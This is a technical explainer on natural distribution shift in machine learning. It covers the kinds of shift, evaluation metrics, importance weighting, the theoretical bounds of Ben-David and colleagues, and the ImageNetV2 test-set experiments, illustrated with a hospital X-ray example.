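# Natural Distribution Shift: How Models Fail When the Data Change Without an Attacker

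## What natural distribution shift is and how it differs from an attack

Natural distribution shift occurs when the data a machine-learning model receives in use differ from its training data, and nobody caused the difference in order to make the model fail. The model may be used in a new place, on new people, or with pictures from a new camera, or conditions may change where it is already in use. A model that passed its developers' tests can then make many more mistakes than they would expect from the results.

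Suppose Hospital B buys a model that estimates the probability of pneumonia from chest X-rays. The model was trained on images from Hospital A and first tested there. Hospital B has older patients, a different make of scanner and less pneumonia, and its doctors have different habits about when to record pneumonia. This difficulty is familiar in medicine. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) cite a neural network for detecting diabetes from retina images, whose laboratory accuracy was a poor guide to how well it worked in clinics, and chest X-ray classifiers that turned out to be brittle.

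X is the input (the X-ray and anything else the model receives, such as the patient's age), and Y is the correct label, pneumonia or no pneumonia. Hospital A's patients follow a joint distribution P(X,Y), which gives the probability of every combination of input and label. Hospital B's patients follow Q(X,Y). Textbook methods assume that P and Q are the same. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) call any difference between P and Q "dataset shift".

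### Four ways for the data to change

A joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

Here P(Y|X) is the probability of pneumonia given a particular X-ray, and P(X|Y) describes what the X-rays of patients with or without pneumonia look like. The standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

Under covariate shift, Q(X) differs from P(X) while Q(Y|X) equals P(Y|X). Hospital B's older patients are more likely to have enlarged hearts and old scars, but among patients of the same age whose X-rays look the same, pneumonia is as common as it was at A. The best diagnostic rule is therefore the same at both hospitals. The model can still lose accuracy because it learned an approximation of that rule from A's patients, and the approximation may be poor for kinds of patients A rarely saw.

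Label shift reverses the roles of X and Y, so Q(Y) differs from P(Y) while Q(X|Y) equals P(X|Y). Suppose 20% of the patients X-rayed at A have pneumonia and only 5% at B, and the disease looks the same in both places. By Bayes' rule, the same shadow on an X-ray that implies a 50% chance of pneumonia at A implies only about a 17% chance at B. Moreno-Torres and colleagues use an older name for this, prior probability shift.

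In concept shift, the relation between input and label changes. If A's radiologists diagnose pneumonia from the X-ray alone and B's doctors also require a positive laboratory test, the same X-ray can have a different label in each hospital. Moreno-Torres and colleagues consider this the hardest kind of shift that researchers had tackled. One difficulty is that B could collect X-rays for years and, without labels, find nothing wrong.

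Subpopulation shift means that the same groups are present in different proportions. Suppose a model is right for 95% of outpatients and 75% of intensive-care patients. If outpatients make up 80% of patients at hospital A and 40% at hospital B, and the rest are in intensive care, average accuracy drops from 91% at A to 83% at B, even though accuracy within each group is the same. Depending on how the groups differ, this may also count as covariate shift or label shift.

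Moreno-Torres and colleagues define the first two terms more strictly than much later work, which classifies a shift only by which factor changed. They reserve covariate shift for problems in which the inputs cause the label, such as credit card fraud, and prior probability shift for problems in which the label causes the inputs. Medical diagnosis usually belongs to the second group, since disease causes symptoms. Under their definitions, the pneumonia example fits label shift cleanly and covariate shift awkwardly. Age fits covariate shift better than the X-ray does, because age raises the risk of pneumonia and does not result from it.

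Hospital B differs from A in all these respects at once, and that is probably the normal situation. Moreno-Torres and colleagues disagreed, writing that combined shifts "appear more rarely than the others" and are so hard that they considered them impossible to solve. But they give no count of cases, and their analysis of how training data are selected suggests that mixtures should be common. Suppose each record has some chance of entering the training set. If that chance depends on neither X nor Y, no shift results. If it depends on one alone, the result can be covariate shift (for X) or label shift (for Y). If it depends on both, any of the kinds can appear, separately or together. A hospital archive looks like the last case because doctors order X-rays based on symptoms and follow up sick patients more carefully than healthy ones, so both the input and the true diagnosis affect which records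 end up with a reliable label. Lenders have the same problem, because they learn who defaults only among the applicants they accepted.

### Measuring the damage

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model gives the right answer. It doesn't distinguish between two kinds of error with very different consequences, so medical studies usually report them separately. The false negative rate is the share of patients with pneumonia whom the model misses. The false positive rate is the share of patients without pneumonia whom it flags. Both depend on the threshold, the score above which the model's output counts as "pneumonia". Lowering the threshold reduces missed cases but increases false alarms.

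AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures performance without requiring a choice of threshold. The curve plots the share of patients with pneumonia whom the model flags against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking.

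Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is correct. When a classifier is 60% confident, it should be correct 60% of the time (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019, *Natural Adversarial Examples*). A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated, for instance if every estimate is twice as high as it should be.

It matters which of these numbers a hospital looks at. Here is the label shift from above, for 1,000 patients at each hospital and a model with a false negative rate and a false positive rate of 10%:

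| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with pneumonia | 200 | 50 |
| Correctly flagged | 180 | 45 |
| Missed | 20 | 5 |
| False alarms | 80 | 95 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Share of alarms that are right | 69% | 32% |

Accuracy has not changed. The two error rates and AUROC cannot change under pure label shift, because the X-rays of sick patients and of healthy patients look the same as before. But two out of three alarms at B are false, and the model's probabilities are too high. A manager who checked only accuracy would conclude that the move had gone well.

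The performance gap is a model's in-distribution performance minus its performance on the shifted test set, which here means the result on fresh patients from A minus the result on patients from B. A model with a larger gap can still be the better choice if it is more accurate after the shift. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it performs worst. In the subpopulation example it is 75% at both hospitals, so computing it at A would have given early warning about B.

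One common reason for a gap is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues give the usual example of cows, which tend to appear on green pasture, so a classifier may label an image "cow" largely because of the grass. Using photographs they collected, they found classifiers that associated snow with shovels, and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. At Hospital A, the equivalent might be a portable scanner that staff use mainly for the sickest patients. A model that recognizes the scanner's style of image will score well at A but lose that advantage at a hospital where every patient gets the portable scanner.

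### Natural, synthetic and adversarial inputs

Taori and colleagues call a shift natural if the test set contains only unmodified images, and synthetic if someone has modified existing images specifically to test robustness. Their synthetic tests include noise, blur, simulated fog and snow, heavy compression, and images repainted in another style. By this definition, X-rays from Hospital B's scanner are natural, but X-rays from Hospital A are synthetic if an engineer has added grain to imitate B's scanner.

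They also count adversarial examples as synthetic, which is correct as far as the pixels go, but an opponent adds something that blur and fog lack. The opponent searches for failure. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, writes the most common form of the attack as an optimization problem. Given an image x with correct label y, find the change δ that solves

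maximize L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where L is the model's loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse, ‖δ‖ is a measure of the size of the change, and ε is the largest size allowed. Attackers often choose ε small enough that a person would notice nothing. Modas concedes that the definition is partly a convention, since what people can perceive is subjective and the size measure only stands in for it.

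For a natural shift, the corresponding quantity is an average:

the mean of L(x, y) over patients drawn from Q

Natural shift involves no maximization. Hospital B's patients would have the same lungs whichever model the hospital used, whereas the attacker's δ depends on the model. This dependence distinguishes the two cases better than comparing the joint distributions does, because Q differs from P in both. Moreno-Torres and colleagues list adversaries among the causes of dataset shift, with spam filtering and network intrusion as examples. A change in spam is natural shift if it happens because new products come on the market, but an attack if it happens because spammers have studied the filter, even though the filter's accuracy falls about as much in both cases.

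The two problems require different measurements. To test against attacks, an evaluator defines a set of allowed changes and searches it for the worst one. The search may miss something, so the error it finds is a lower limit on the worst-case error, and a stronger attack can later raise that limit. To test against a natural shift, the evaluator needs labelled cases from the new population. A random sample gives an average error with an ordinary margin of uncertainty, but only for that population, so results from Hospital B are weak evidence of how the model will perform at Hospital C. One measurement also can't replace the other, because a model could be right for 99% of B's patients even if an attacker could reverse its answer on nearly every one of their X-rays.

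Defences differ for the same reason. A defender can train the model on attacked images, check who submits images, or limit how often outsiders may query the model, but the attacker may then look for a way around these measures. For a natural shift, the useful steps are to collect labelled X-rays from B, adjust the threshold or retrain, and keep checking. B's patients may change again, but not in order to defeat the fix. Taori and colleagues found that protection against attacks seldom carried over to natural shifts. The European Union's AI Act also deals with errors and attacks in separate provisions.

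### ImageNet-A: unmodified photographs, chosen because models fail on them

Some test sets fall between natural shift and attack. The best known is ImageNet-A, which Hendrycks and colleagues built to test classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. They picked 200 of the categories and downloaded photographs from iNaturalist, Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo. They then ran two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on ten crops of every photograph. They discarded a photograph if either version classified any crop correctly or gave the correct category more than 15% confidence. They also kept at most 15 examples of any particular confusion, such as a Persian cat classified as a lynx. Finally, graduate students reviewed the remaining photographs and kept clear ones that showed only one category.

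The resulting dataset, ImageNet-A, contains 7,500 photographs. Typical classifiers score 90% or more on ordinary ImageNet pictures from the same 200 categories, but a newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.17% on ImageNet-A. Hendrycks and colleagues put human accuracy at about 90%. Models that had played no part in the filtering also did poorly. DeiT-base, a transformer without ResNet-50's convolutions, did much better than most but still scored only 28.2%.

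This is a natural shift by the pixel rule, and Taori and colleagues also classify it as one, in a separate category they call "adversarially filtered". The selection process looks more like an attack, though, with the researchers acting as the opponent and choosing from real photographs instead of a set of allowed changes. Hendrycks and colleagues started with 81,413 photographs of dragonflies. The ResNet-50 filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, and the students chose 80. So both classifiers failed by this demanding standard on about 11% of the dragonfly photographs, and about one in a thousand entered the test set. A naturalist who used such a classifier on dragonflies would see an error rate far below 98%. The ImageNet-A score is useless for predicting performance in any real population, but it is rather good evidence that different models share the same blind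 spots.

Taori and colleagues add a reason for caution even there. They plotted models' scores on ImageNet-A against their scores on ordinary ImageNet and found a "knee" in the curve at the accuracy of ResNet-50. Models below that point scored close to chance, which is 0.5% with 200 categories. Above it, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. Test sets not filtered against a model showed smaller initial drops and much slower recovery. ImageNet-A's difficulty therefore comes partly from the photographs and partly from the model used to select them. Something similar happened with Swag, a filtered test of common-sense reasoning in language. When Swag came out, the best model scored 59%, against 85% for a human expert. Two months later, a new model, BERT, scored 86%.

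A less famous borderline case comes from video. Taori and colleagues also used sets of neighbouring frames that look nearly identical to people, and scored each model on the frame in each set where it did worst. Nobody had edited the frames, but the score is still a worst case within a small set, much as in Modas's formula. It measures how consistent a model is rather than its average accuracy on video.

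### From survey statistics to AI safety

Statisticians worked on this problem before it had an agreed name. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, studied sample surveys and designed experiments, where the observed inputs are distributed differently from those in the whole population. He proposed weighting each observation. When the statistical model is only an approximation, the best weight in large samples is the input's density in the population divided by its density in the sample, or Q(X)/P(X) in the notation of the hospital example.

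Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, described "population drift" and quoted a colleague, Hoadley, who warned that a test sample is supposed to represent the future population but is usually a random sample of the current one. Hand compared a simple linear classifier with a more elaborate decision tree and argued that the tree's apparent advantage faded as the population changed, because the tree had learned fine distinctions specific to the old data.

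The 2009 book *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, introduced the term "dataset shift". Three years later, Moreno-Torres and colleagues still found rival names in use, including "concept drift", "changing environments" and "fracture points". They also found incompatible definitions of covariate shift, in one case within a single paper.

Distributional shift became a named topic in AI safety in 2016, when Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper listed robustness to distributional shift as one of five research problems about accidents, or unintended harm. Its example was a cleaning robot whose habits, learned in an office, might be dangerous on a factory floor. They worried that a system could perform poorly in a new setting, and also that it could do so while remaining confident that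 it was doing well, which is a failure of calibration as much as of accuracy. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a 2026 survey of large general-purpose models by Yang, Han and colleagues, still separates distribution shift from attacks. It includes performance under distribution shift in its definition of reliability, discusses attacks in a chapter on security, and leaves the deliberate misuse of AI to other work.

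## Theory: what can be guaranteed when the data change

A test on fresh patients from Hospital A comes with a guarantee. Suppose the hospital draws 10,000 patients at random from P and the model errs on 5% of them. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of random samples, a test of this size has at least a 95% chance of landing within 1.4 percentage points of the model's true error on P. This holds for any model and any disease, as long as the patients are a random sample from P.

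Hospital B's patients are not drawn from the same distribution as hospital A's, and without further assumptions the guarantee no longer holds at all. If some kinds of X-ray occur at B but never at A, the model could be right on all of them or wrong on all of them, and testing more patients from A would not help to tell which. Even if every patient at B resembles some patient at A, the error at B can be far higher. The kinds of patients on whom the model errs make up 5% of the total at A, but they could make up nearly everyone at B. The error at B would then approach 100%, although the correct diagnostic rule had not changed. The selection of images for ImageNet-A had much the same effect.

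Any guarantee about Q therefore needs an assumption about how Q relates to P.

### Importance weighting under covariate shift

Under covariate shift, Q(y|x) equals P(y|x), which is enough to rewrite the error at B as an average over A's patients:

err_Q = Σₓ Q(x) Σ_y Q(y|x) L(x,y)

= Σₓ P(x) · [Q(x)/P(x)] · Σ_y P(y|x) L(x,y)

= the mean of w(x) · L(x,y) over patients drawn from P, where w(x) = Q(x)/P(x)

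Shimodaira proposed these weights in 2000. Suppose patients under 65 make up 80% of A's patients and 40% of B's, and the model errs on 4% of younger patients and 15% of older ones. Its error at A is 6.2%. The weights are 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for the young and 0.6/0.2 = 3 for the old, so the weighted error is 0.8 × 0.5 × 4% + 0.2 × 3 × 15% = 10.6%. This is the model's error at B, calculated without any labeled X-rays from B. To use the weights in training, an engineer multiplies each patient's loss by w(x), and the learning algorithm then minimizes an estimate of the error at B.

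For X-rays, where counting cases isn't feasible, the engineer can estimate the weights with a second classifier. The engineer pools equal numbers of X-rays from the two hospitals and trains the classifier to tell which hospital each came from. If it gives probability b(x) that image x came from hospital B, the weight is b(x)/(1 − b(x)).

The method fails where A has no data. If A treats no children and children make up 10% of B's patients, the ratio is undefined for them, and the weighted average covers only the other 90%. According to *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019), such gaps are typical of the high-dimensional problems in modern machine learning. Images are one example, since every pixel is a variable.

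Extreme weights can make the estimate unreliable even where A does have data. Suppose 100 of A's 10,000 patients are over 85, while half of B's are. Each of those 100 patients gets a weight of 50, and everyone else gets about 0.5. One more error among the 100 raises the estimate of B's error by half a percentage point, compared with a hundredth of a point in an unweighted average. A common measure of the lost precision is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which here is about 400. The 10,000 records therefore give an estimate roughly as precise as 400 patients from B would. The estimate is correct on average over many samples, but the estimate from any one sample can be far off.

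The problem can get much worse with images. If B's scanner leaves a recognizable texture on every picture, the second classifier can separate the hospitals almost perfectly, even though the texture may have nothing to do with pneumonia. The ratio b(x)/(1 − b(x)) then becomes very large or close to zero.

A cap on the weights does give a guarantee, but only if the cap is known. If w(x) never exceeds M, the formula implies that the error at B is at most M times the error at A. In the age example M is 3, so an error of 6.2% at A means an error of at most 18.6% at B. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) lists a version of this cap, the "weight-ratio" assumption, as a stronger notion of similarity between two populations than most.

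### Correcting for label shift

Label shift leaves the model's error rates among sick and among healthy patients unchanged. Doctors usually quote them as sensitivity (the share of sick patients the model flags) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it does not flag). The positive predictive value, or the share of alarms that are right, also depends on the prevalence π, the share of patients who are sick:

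positive predictive value = sensitivity · π / [sensitivity · π + (1 − specificity) · (1 − π)]

With sensitivity and specificity of 90%, this gives the earlier table's 69% at A (0.18/0.26, at 20% prevalence) and 32% at B (0.045/0.14, at 5%). A negative result is more reliable at B, where only 0.6% of unflagged patients have pneumonia, compared with 2.7% at A. For 69% of flagged patients at B to have pneumonia, the false positive rate would have to drop from 10% to about 2% with no loss of sensitivity.

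B can work out its own prevalence without labels. A's labelled test patients supply a confusion matrix, a table of how often the model gives each answer for each true label:

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90% | 10% |
| Not flagged | 10% | 90% |

The model must therefore flag a share 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π) of all patients at B. B finds that the model flags 14% and solves for π = (0.14 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 5%. With more than two labels, the same calculation is π = C⁻¹μ, where C is the confusion matrix, μ lists how often the model gives each answer at B, and π lists the label frequencies at B.

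Once B knows its prevalence, it can correct the model's probabilities by multiplying the odds of pneumonia by (0.05/0.20)/(0.95/0.80), or 0.21. A 50% chance at A then becomes 17% at B.

The correction divides by the difference between sensitivity and the false positive rate, which is 0.8 in this case. For a poor model with rates of 55% and 45%, the divisor is 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the share of patients flagged becomes an error of ten points in the estimated prevalence. The assumption that these rates stay the same at B is a bigger worry. If B's scanner raises the false positive rate to 15%, the model flags 18.75% of patients and B calculates a prevalence of 10.9%, more than twice the truth. B can't detect the mistake from the number of alarms, because a real prevalence of 10.9% with unchanged rates would have produced the same number.

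### Changing the mix of groups

Subpopulation shift, in which only the proportions of the groups change, allows a simpler guarantee. If a model errs on 5% of one group and 20% of another, its overall error is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5% when the groups are split 90/10, and 12.5% when they are split 50/50. Overall error is a weighted average of the group errors, so it can't exceed 20% for any mix of the two groups. This guarantee holds only if the new data contain no third group and the error within each group stays the same.

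The ceiling also suggests training a model to have the lowest possible error under the least favourable mix. That mix puts all its weight on the worst group, so this amounts to minimizing the worst group's error. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, applied this idea to TabPFN, a pretrained model that predicts a new row of a table by comparing it with labelled rows supplied as context. In their simulation, two majority groups each made up 45% of the training data and two minority groups 5% each, while the test data had equal numbers from all four. Accuracy averaged about 66% across groups but was about 31% on the worst group.

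The lopsided training mix did harm there that the 90/10 calculation leaves out, because it also affected how the model treated each row. For a typical majority row, 97% of the model's attention weight (how much each context row counts in the prediction) fell on rows from the same group, compared with only 23% for a typical minority row. The minority figure rose to 56% after Kim and colleagues adjusted 8,320 of the model's parameters to reduce the worst group's loss, using groups they had estimated from the data. The data are artificial and only the proportions change, so the 31% illustrates the mechanism and is not an estimate for any real population.

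### A shortcut that wins in training

Suppose, in the portable-scanner example, that the type of scanner agrees with the diagnosis for 95% of patients at A but only 50% at B, while a shadow on the lung agrees with it for 80% at either hospital. Empirical risk minimization, the ordinary method of training for the lowest average error on the training data, selects scanner type over the shadow at A because it gives 95% accuracy rather than 80%. At B, scanner type gives only 50% accuracy, while the shadow would still give 80%.

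Letting the model use both features does not solve the problem. This example assumes that half the patients at each hospital are sick and that the two features err independently. In A's data, the odds that the scanner feature is right are 19 to 1, while the odds for the shadow are only 4 to 1. When the two disagree, the odds are 19 to 4 in favour of the scanner, so the best possible classifier for A always follows it. The classifier should be about 83% confident in those cases, but at B it would be right in 20% of them.

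A larger test at hospital A would only confirm the choice. Importance weighting doesn't help either, because the chance of pneumonia given both features has changed, which makes this concept shift. Training data from other hospitals would help, but a third of all the data would have to come from hospitals like B before the shadow predicted pneumonia as well as the scanner did.

### The Ben-David bound

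The guarantees so far each assume one particular kind of shift. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that also allows the relation of label to input to change. Let H be the set of classifiers that the training method can choose from. Then for every classifier h in H:

err_Q(h) ≤ err_P(h) + ½ d(P,Q) + λ

The full theorem has an extra allowance for sampling error, which shrinks as the hospitals supply more unlabelled data.

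- err_P(h) is the classifier's error at A.
- d(P,Q) measures how far apart the two sets of inputs are, as far as classifiers in H can tell. For any two classifiers in H, take the share of patients on whom they disagree at A and the share at B. The largest difference between those shares, over all pairs, is ½ d.
- λ is the lowest combined error, err_P + err_Q, that any single classifier in H achieves at the two hospitals.

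The proof compares h with h\*, the classifier that achieves λ. At B, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where the two disagree, so err_Q(h) is at most err_Q(h\*) plus their disagreement rate at B. By the definition of d, that rate exceeds their disagreement rate at A by at most ½ d. At A, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most err_P(h) + err_P(h\*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound, because the two errors of h\* sum to λ.

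A's labelled patients are enough to measure err_P(h). Unlabelled X-rays from both hospitals are enough to estimate d, at least roughly, again by training a classifier to tell the hospitals apart. But λ includes an error at B, which nobody can measure without correct diagnoses from B. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues remark that anyone with enough such diagnoses to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a classifier from elsewhere. λ can also be large when d is zero. If the hospitals differ only in whether a diagnosis requires a laboratory test, no single classifier will be accurate at both.

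The paper tested the theory by classifying Amazon reviews of five kinds of product as positive or negative, with clothing as the new domain. It treated λ as negligible, which seems reasonable for words of praise and complaint. Even with λ ignored, the estimated distance from books or DVDs to clothing was well above ½, so the bound could not guarantee better results than a coin flip. The estimate was also a lower limit on d, and a valid guarantee needs an upper limit. The distances did order the products correctly, since classifiers trained on more distant products made more errors on clothing.

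Another weakness of the bound is that it can be lower for the worse classifier, as the shortcut example shows. Suppose H contains only two rules, "follow the scanner" and "follow the shadow". They disagree on 23% of patients at A and 50% at B, so ½ d is 27%. The shadow rule has the lower combined error, 20% + 20%, so λ is 40%. The bound is 5% + 27% + 40% = 72% for the scanner rule and 87% for the shadow rule. Both bounds are true, but the actual error at B is 50% for the scanner rule and only 20% for the shadow rule. This can always happen, because d and λ are the same for every classifier in H, so the bound ranks them only by their error at A.

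The same paper also covers the case where some labels from B are available. It analyses training on a weighted mix of the two errors, α · err_Q + (1 − α) · err_P, and works out which α gives the best bound. With settings close to those of the review experiment, once there were about 3,130 labelled examples from the new domain, the best bound came from ignoring the old domain entirely, even if it had unlimited data.

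### What no method can promise without labels from the new place

An upper bound can be pessimistic, but *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that no method with labels only from the old place can beat it in general, even if it also trains on B's unlabelled X-rays. The paper considers three assumptions: covariate shift, a small distance d and a small λ. Covariate shift plus only one of the other two is not enough to guarantee a low error in the new place. For example, if covariate shift holds and λ is small but d may be large, then for any such method and any amount of data there are problems on which, at least half the time, the method's error in the new place is 50% or more.

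One of their examples shows that a rule can fail at B even when covariate shift holds and d is small. In it, 2,000 points lie on a line and alternate between the hospitals. All of A's points have label 0 and all of B's have label 1. H consists of rules that assign label 1 below some cut-off and label 0 from there on. Any interval contains the same share of A's points as of B's to within 0.1 percentage points, so d is tiny. Covariate shift also holds, because no point occurs at both hospitals and so none has conflicting labels. But any rule in H that labels all of A's points correctly mislabels at least 999 of B's 1,000.

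The authors argue that the result doesn't depend on A having no data on any of B's points, since it would still hold if each of those points had a minute probability at A. They also argue that realistic problems resemble the example in one respect. When there are far more possible inputs than data points, the same input almost never appears in both samples, so any pattern of labels is consistent with covariate shift. No two patients produce identical X-rays, for example, so for raw images covariate shift is close to an empty assumption unless we also assume that similar images have similar labels.

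Importance weighting can also fail. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues constructed pairs of problems that look identical in the available data, but reweighting greatly improves the result in one and badly damages it in the other. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, found that even under very strong assumptions, the amount of data needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. They also found, though, that in some settings most of this data can be unlabelled examples from the new place, which are usually cheap to collect.

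All of these results are worst-case. They rule out a guarantee of success, but a method may still work on most problems that hospitals actually have. Even the impossibility paper says that domain adaptation clearly works in practice.

### Splitting a performance drop into its causes

Once B has labelled some patients, perhaps enough to test a model but too few to train one, it can ask why the model got worse. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, split the drop into a part due to changed inputs and a part due to a changed relation of label to input. Comparing the relation at the two hospitals makes sense only for patients whom both hospitals see, so they define a shared population with density

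s(x) proportional to p(x) · q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)]

where p and q are the densities of inputs at A and B. It is high only where both are high. The method then moves from A to B in steps, changing either the patients or the labels at each step.

To continue the age example, suppose the relation has changed too, so that at B the model errs on 6% of younger patients and 20% of older ones. The formula gives a shared population that is 64% young and 36% old:

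| Patients | Relation of label to input | Error | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | A's | 6.20% | |
| Shared | A's | 7.96% | +1.76 |
| Shared | B's | 11.04% | +3.08 |
| Hospital B | B's | 14.40% | +3.36 |

Changed inputs account for 5.12 of the 8.20 points and the changed relation for 3.08. In practice, the analyst constructs the shared population by weighting real patients, using a classifier that tells the hospitals apart. Each patient from A is weighted in proportion to the probability that a patient with the same inputs would come from B, and each patient from B in proportion to the probability of coming from A. When the two samples are the same size, these weights lie between 0 and 1, so they can't become arbitrarily large as importance weights can.

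The two causes need different fixes. If the inputs have changed but the relation has not, A's labels are still correct for B's patients, and an engineer can reweight A's records or collect more cases of the kinds of patients A rarely saw. If the relation has changed, more data from A would teach the model the wrong rule more precisely. B then has to label its own cases or find a variable that explains the difference.

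Cai and colleagues tested this on US census records, predicting whether a person had a job. They trained a model in West Virginia without information on education. It was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. Using their method, they attributed much of the loss to a change in how the inputs related to employment. Adding education and retraining, still only on West Virginia, raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. They also trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and applied it to the general population. Most of the loss came from inputs that were rare or absent in training, and collecting data on all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When young people were only overrepresented, reweighting the existing data was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

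These tests use shifts set up for the purpose, so they are decent evidence that the diagnosis works but no evidence of how often each problem occurs. The Maryland case also shows that the diagnosis depends on which variables the model receives. Without education, the relation between inputs and outcome had changed, but once education was included, much of that difference counted as a change in inputs. If a type of patient never appears at A, no one can tell whether the relation changed for them, because A has no data on such patients to compare.

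The same analysis helped explain why DANN, or domain-adversarial neural network, did no better overall than ordinary training on satellite images. DANN is a training method that learns internal features whose distribution is hard to tell apart between the old and new data. Cai and colleagues applied it with training images from before 2013 and test images from 2016 onwards. It reduced the loss from changed features, but the loss from a changed relation between features and labels grew.

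The two hospitals show one way this can happen. If a model's features make A and B indistinguishable, it must flag the same share of patients at both. But 20% of A's patients are sick and only 5% of B's, so its error rates at the two hospitals must add up to at least 15%, whatever share it flags. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao et al.) proves a general lower bound of this kind for cases where label frequencies differ.

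### Which shifts occur, and how large they are

All these results take the size of the shift as an input. A hospital that knows M, the new mix of groups or λ can calculate a guarantee, but no theorem gives those values for a particular pair of hospitals, or shows whether next year's shift will come from older patients or a new scanner. Guarantees against attack don't solve this, because, as Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*, they may require a threat model that natural shift does not imply. For example, a proof that no change smaller than ε can alter the diagnosis does not cover a scanner that changes every image by more than ε.

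The bounds are also too loose to explain patterns that researchers later measured, such as the nearly straight line that often relates models' ordinary accuracy to their accuracy after a shift. If a model errs on 5% of patients at A and λ is unknown, an error of either 6% or 60% at B is consistent with the theory, and someone has to label patients at B to find out the actual rate.

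## Experiments with newly collected test sets

The most direct way to measure the loss is to keep the task and the trained model fixed, collect new labelled examples, and compare the model's score on them with its score on the original test set. Because the model doesn't change, the experimenter only has to explain how the examples differ, but this is hard. The new examples may be unfamiliar to the model, harder for any model, or labelled in a way that marks reasonable answers as wrong. Each of these lowers the score, and much of the research below is a dispute about which one caused the drop.

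### Rebuilding ImageNet's test set

Researchers had been tuning classifiers against the same ImageNet test images for almost ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) wanted to know whether the scores would hold up on new images collected in the same way, so they tried to keep the shift as small as possible.

To build ImageNetV2, a new test set of 10,000 images, Recht et al. searched Flickr, which the original ImageNet team had also used, and considered only photographs uploaded in a similar period. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, then looked at grids of 48 photographs and selected those that showed a given category. At least ten workers saw each photograph, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The grids also included some original ImageNet photographs to measure their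 selection frequencies too. For each category, the researchers drew ten new photographs whose frequencies followed the same distribution as the originals'. For example, if 40% of the original goldfish photographs had a frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, so would four of the ten new ones. Finally, the researchers reviewed the photographs themselves and removed any that were wrong for their category.

Every model did worse on it, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points:

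| Model | Original test set | ImageNetV2 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (best on the original) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

The best model's accuracy fell from 96% to 90% on a more lenient measure, which counts a model as right if any of its top five guesses is correct. Recht and colleagues equate that drop with about five years of progress. They also rebuilt the test set of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten categories, and found drops of 3 to 15 points.

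To find the cause, they split the increase in error into three parts. Let S be the old test set and S′ the new one, and let D and D′ be the populations of images from which they come:

err_S′ − err_S = (err_D − err_S) + (err_D′ − err_D) + (err_S′ − err_D′)

The last term is random variation from drawing the new sample. With 10,000 images, it should stay within about one percentage point, far too little to explain the drop.

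The term err_D − err_S measures overfitting to the old test set. Developers who keep whichever settings score best on the same images end up with a flattering score. Later models have had more of this tuning, so their gains should shrink on new images. They didn't. On ImageNet the scores lay close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

Each additional point of accuracy on the old test set came with 1.1 additional points on the new one, and the models kept almost the same ranking. Recht and colleagues concluded that overfitting was an unlikely explanation, though they conceded that overfitting would not affect the slope if it lowered every model's accuracy on the new test set by the same amount.

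That leaves err_D′ − err_D, a difference between the two populations of images. To see how much the selection of images mattered, they assembled two more test sets from the same Flickr candidates:

| Choice of images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies matched to the original (ImageNetV2) | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
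| The ten highest in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs of the same categories from the same website, but accuracy varies by 14 points across them. Accuracy varies by about as much among all the convolutional networks after AlexNet that the group tested.

They also offered a simple model of how harder images could produce a straight line. Suppose image difficulty follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and a classifier with skill s is right about an image of difficulty τ with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging over images gives

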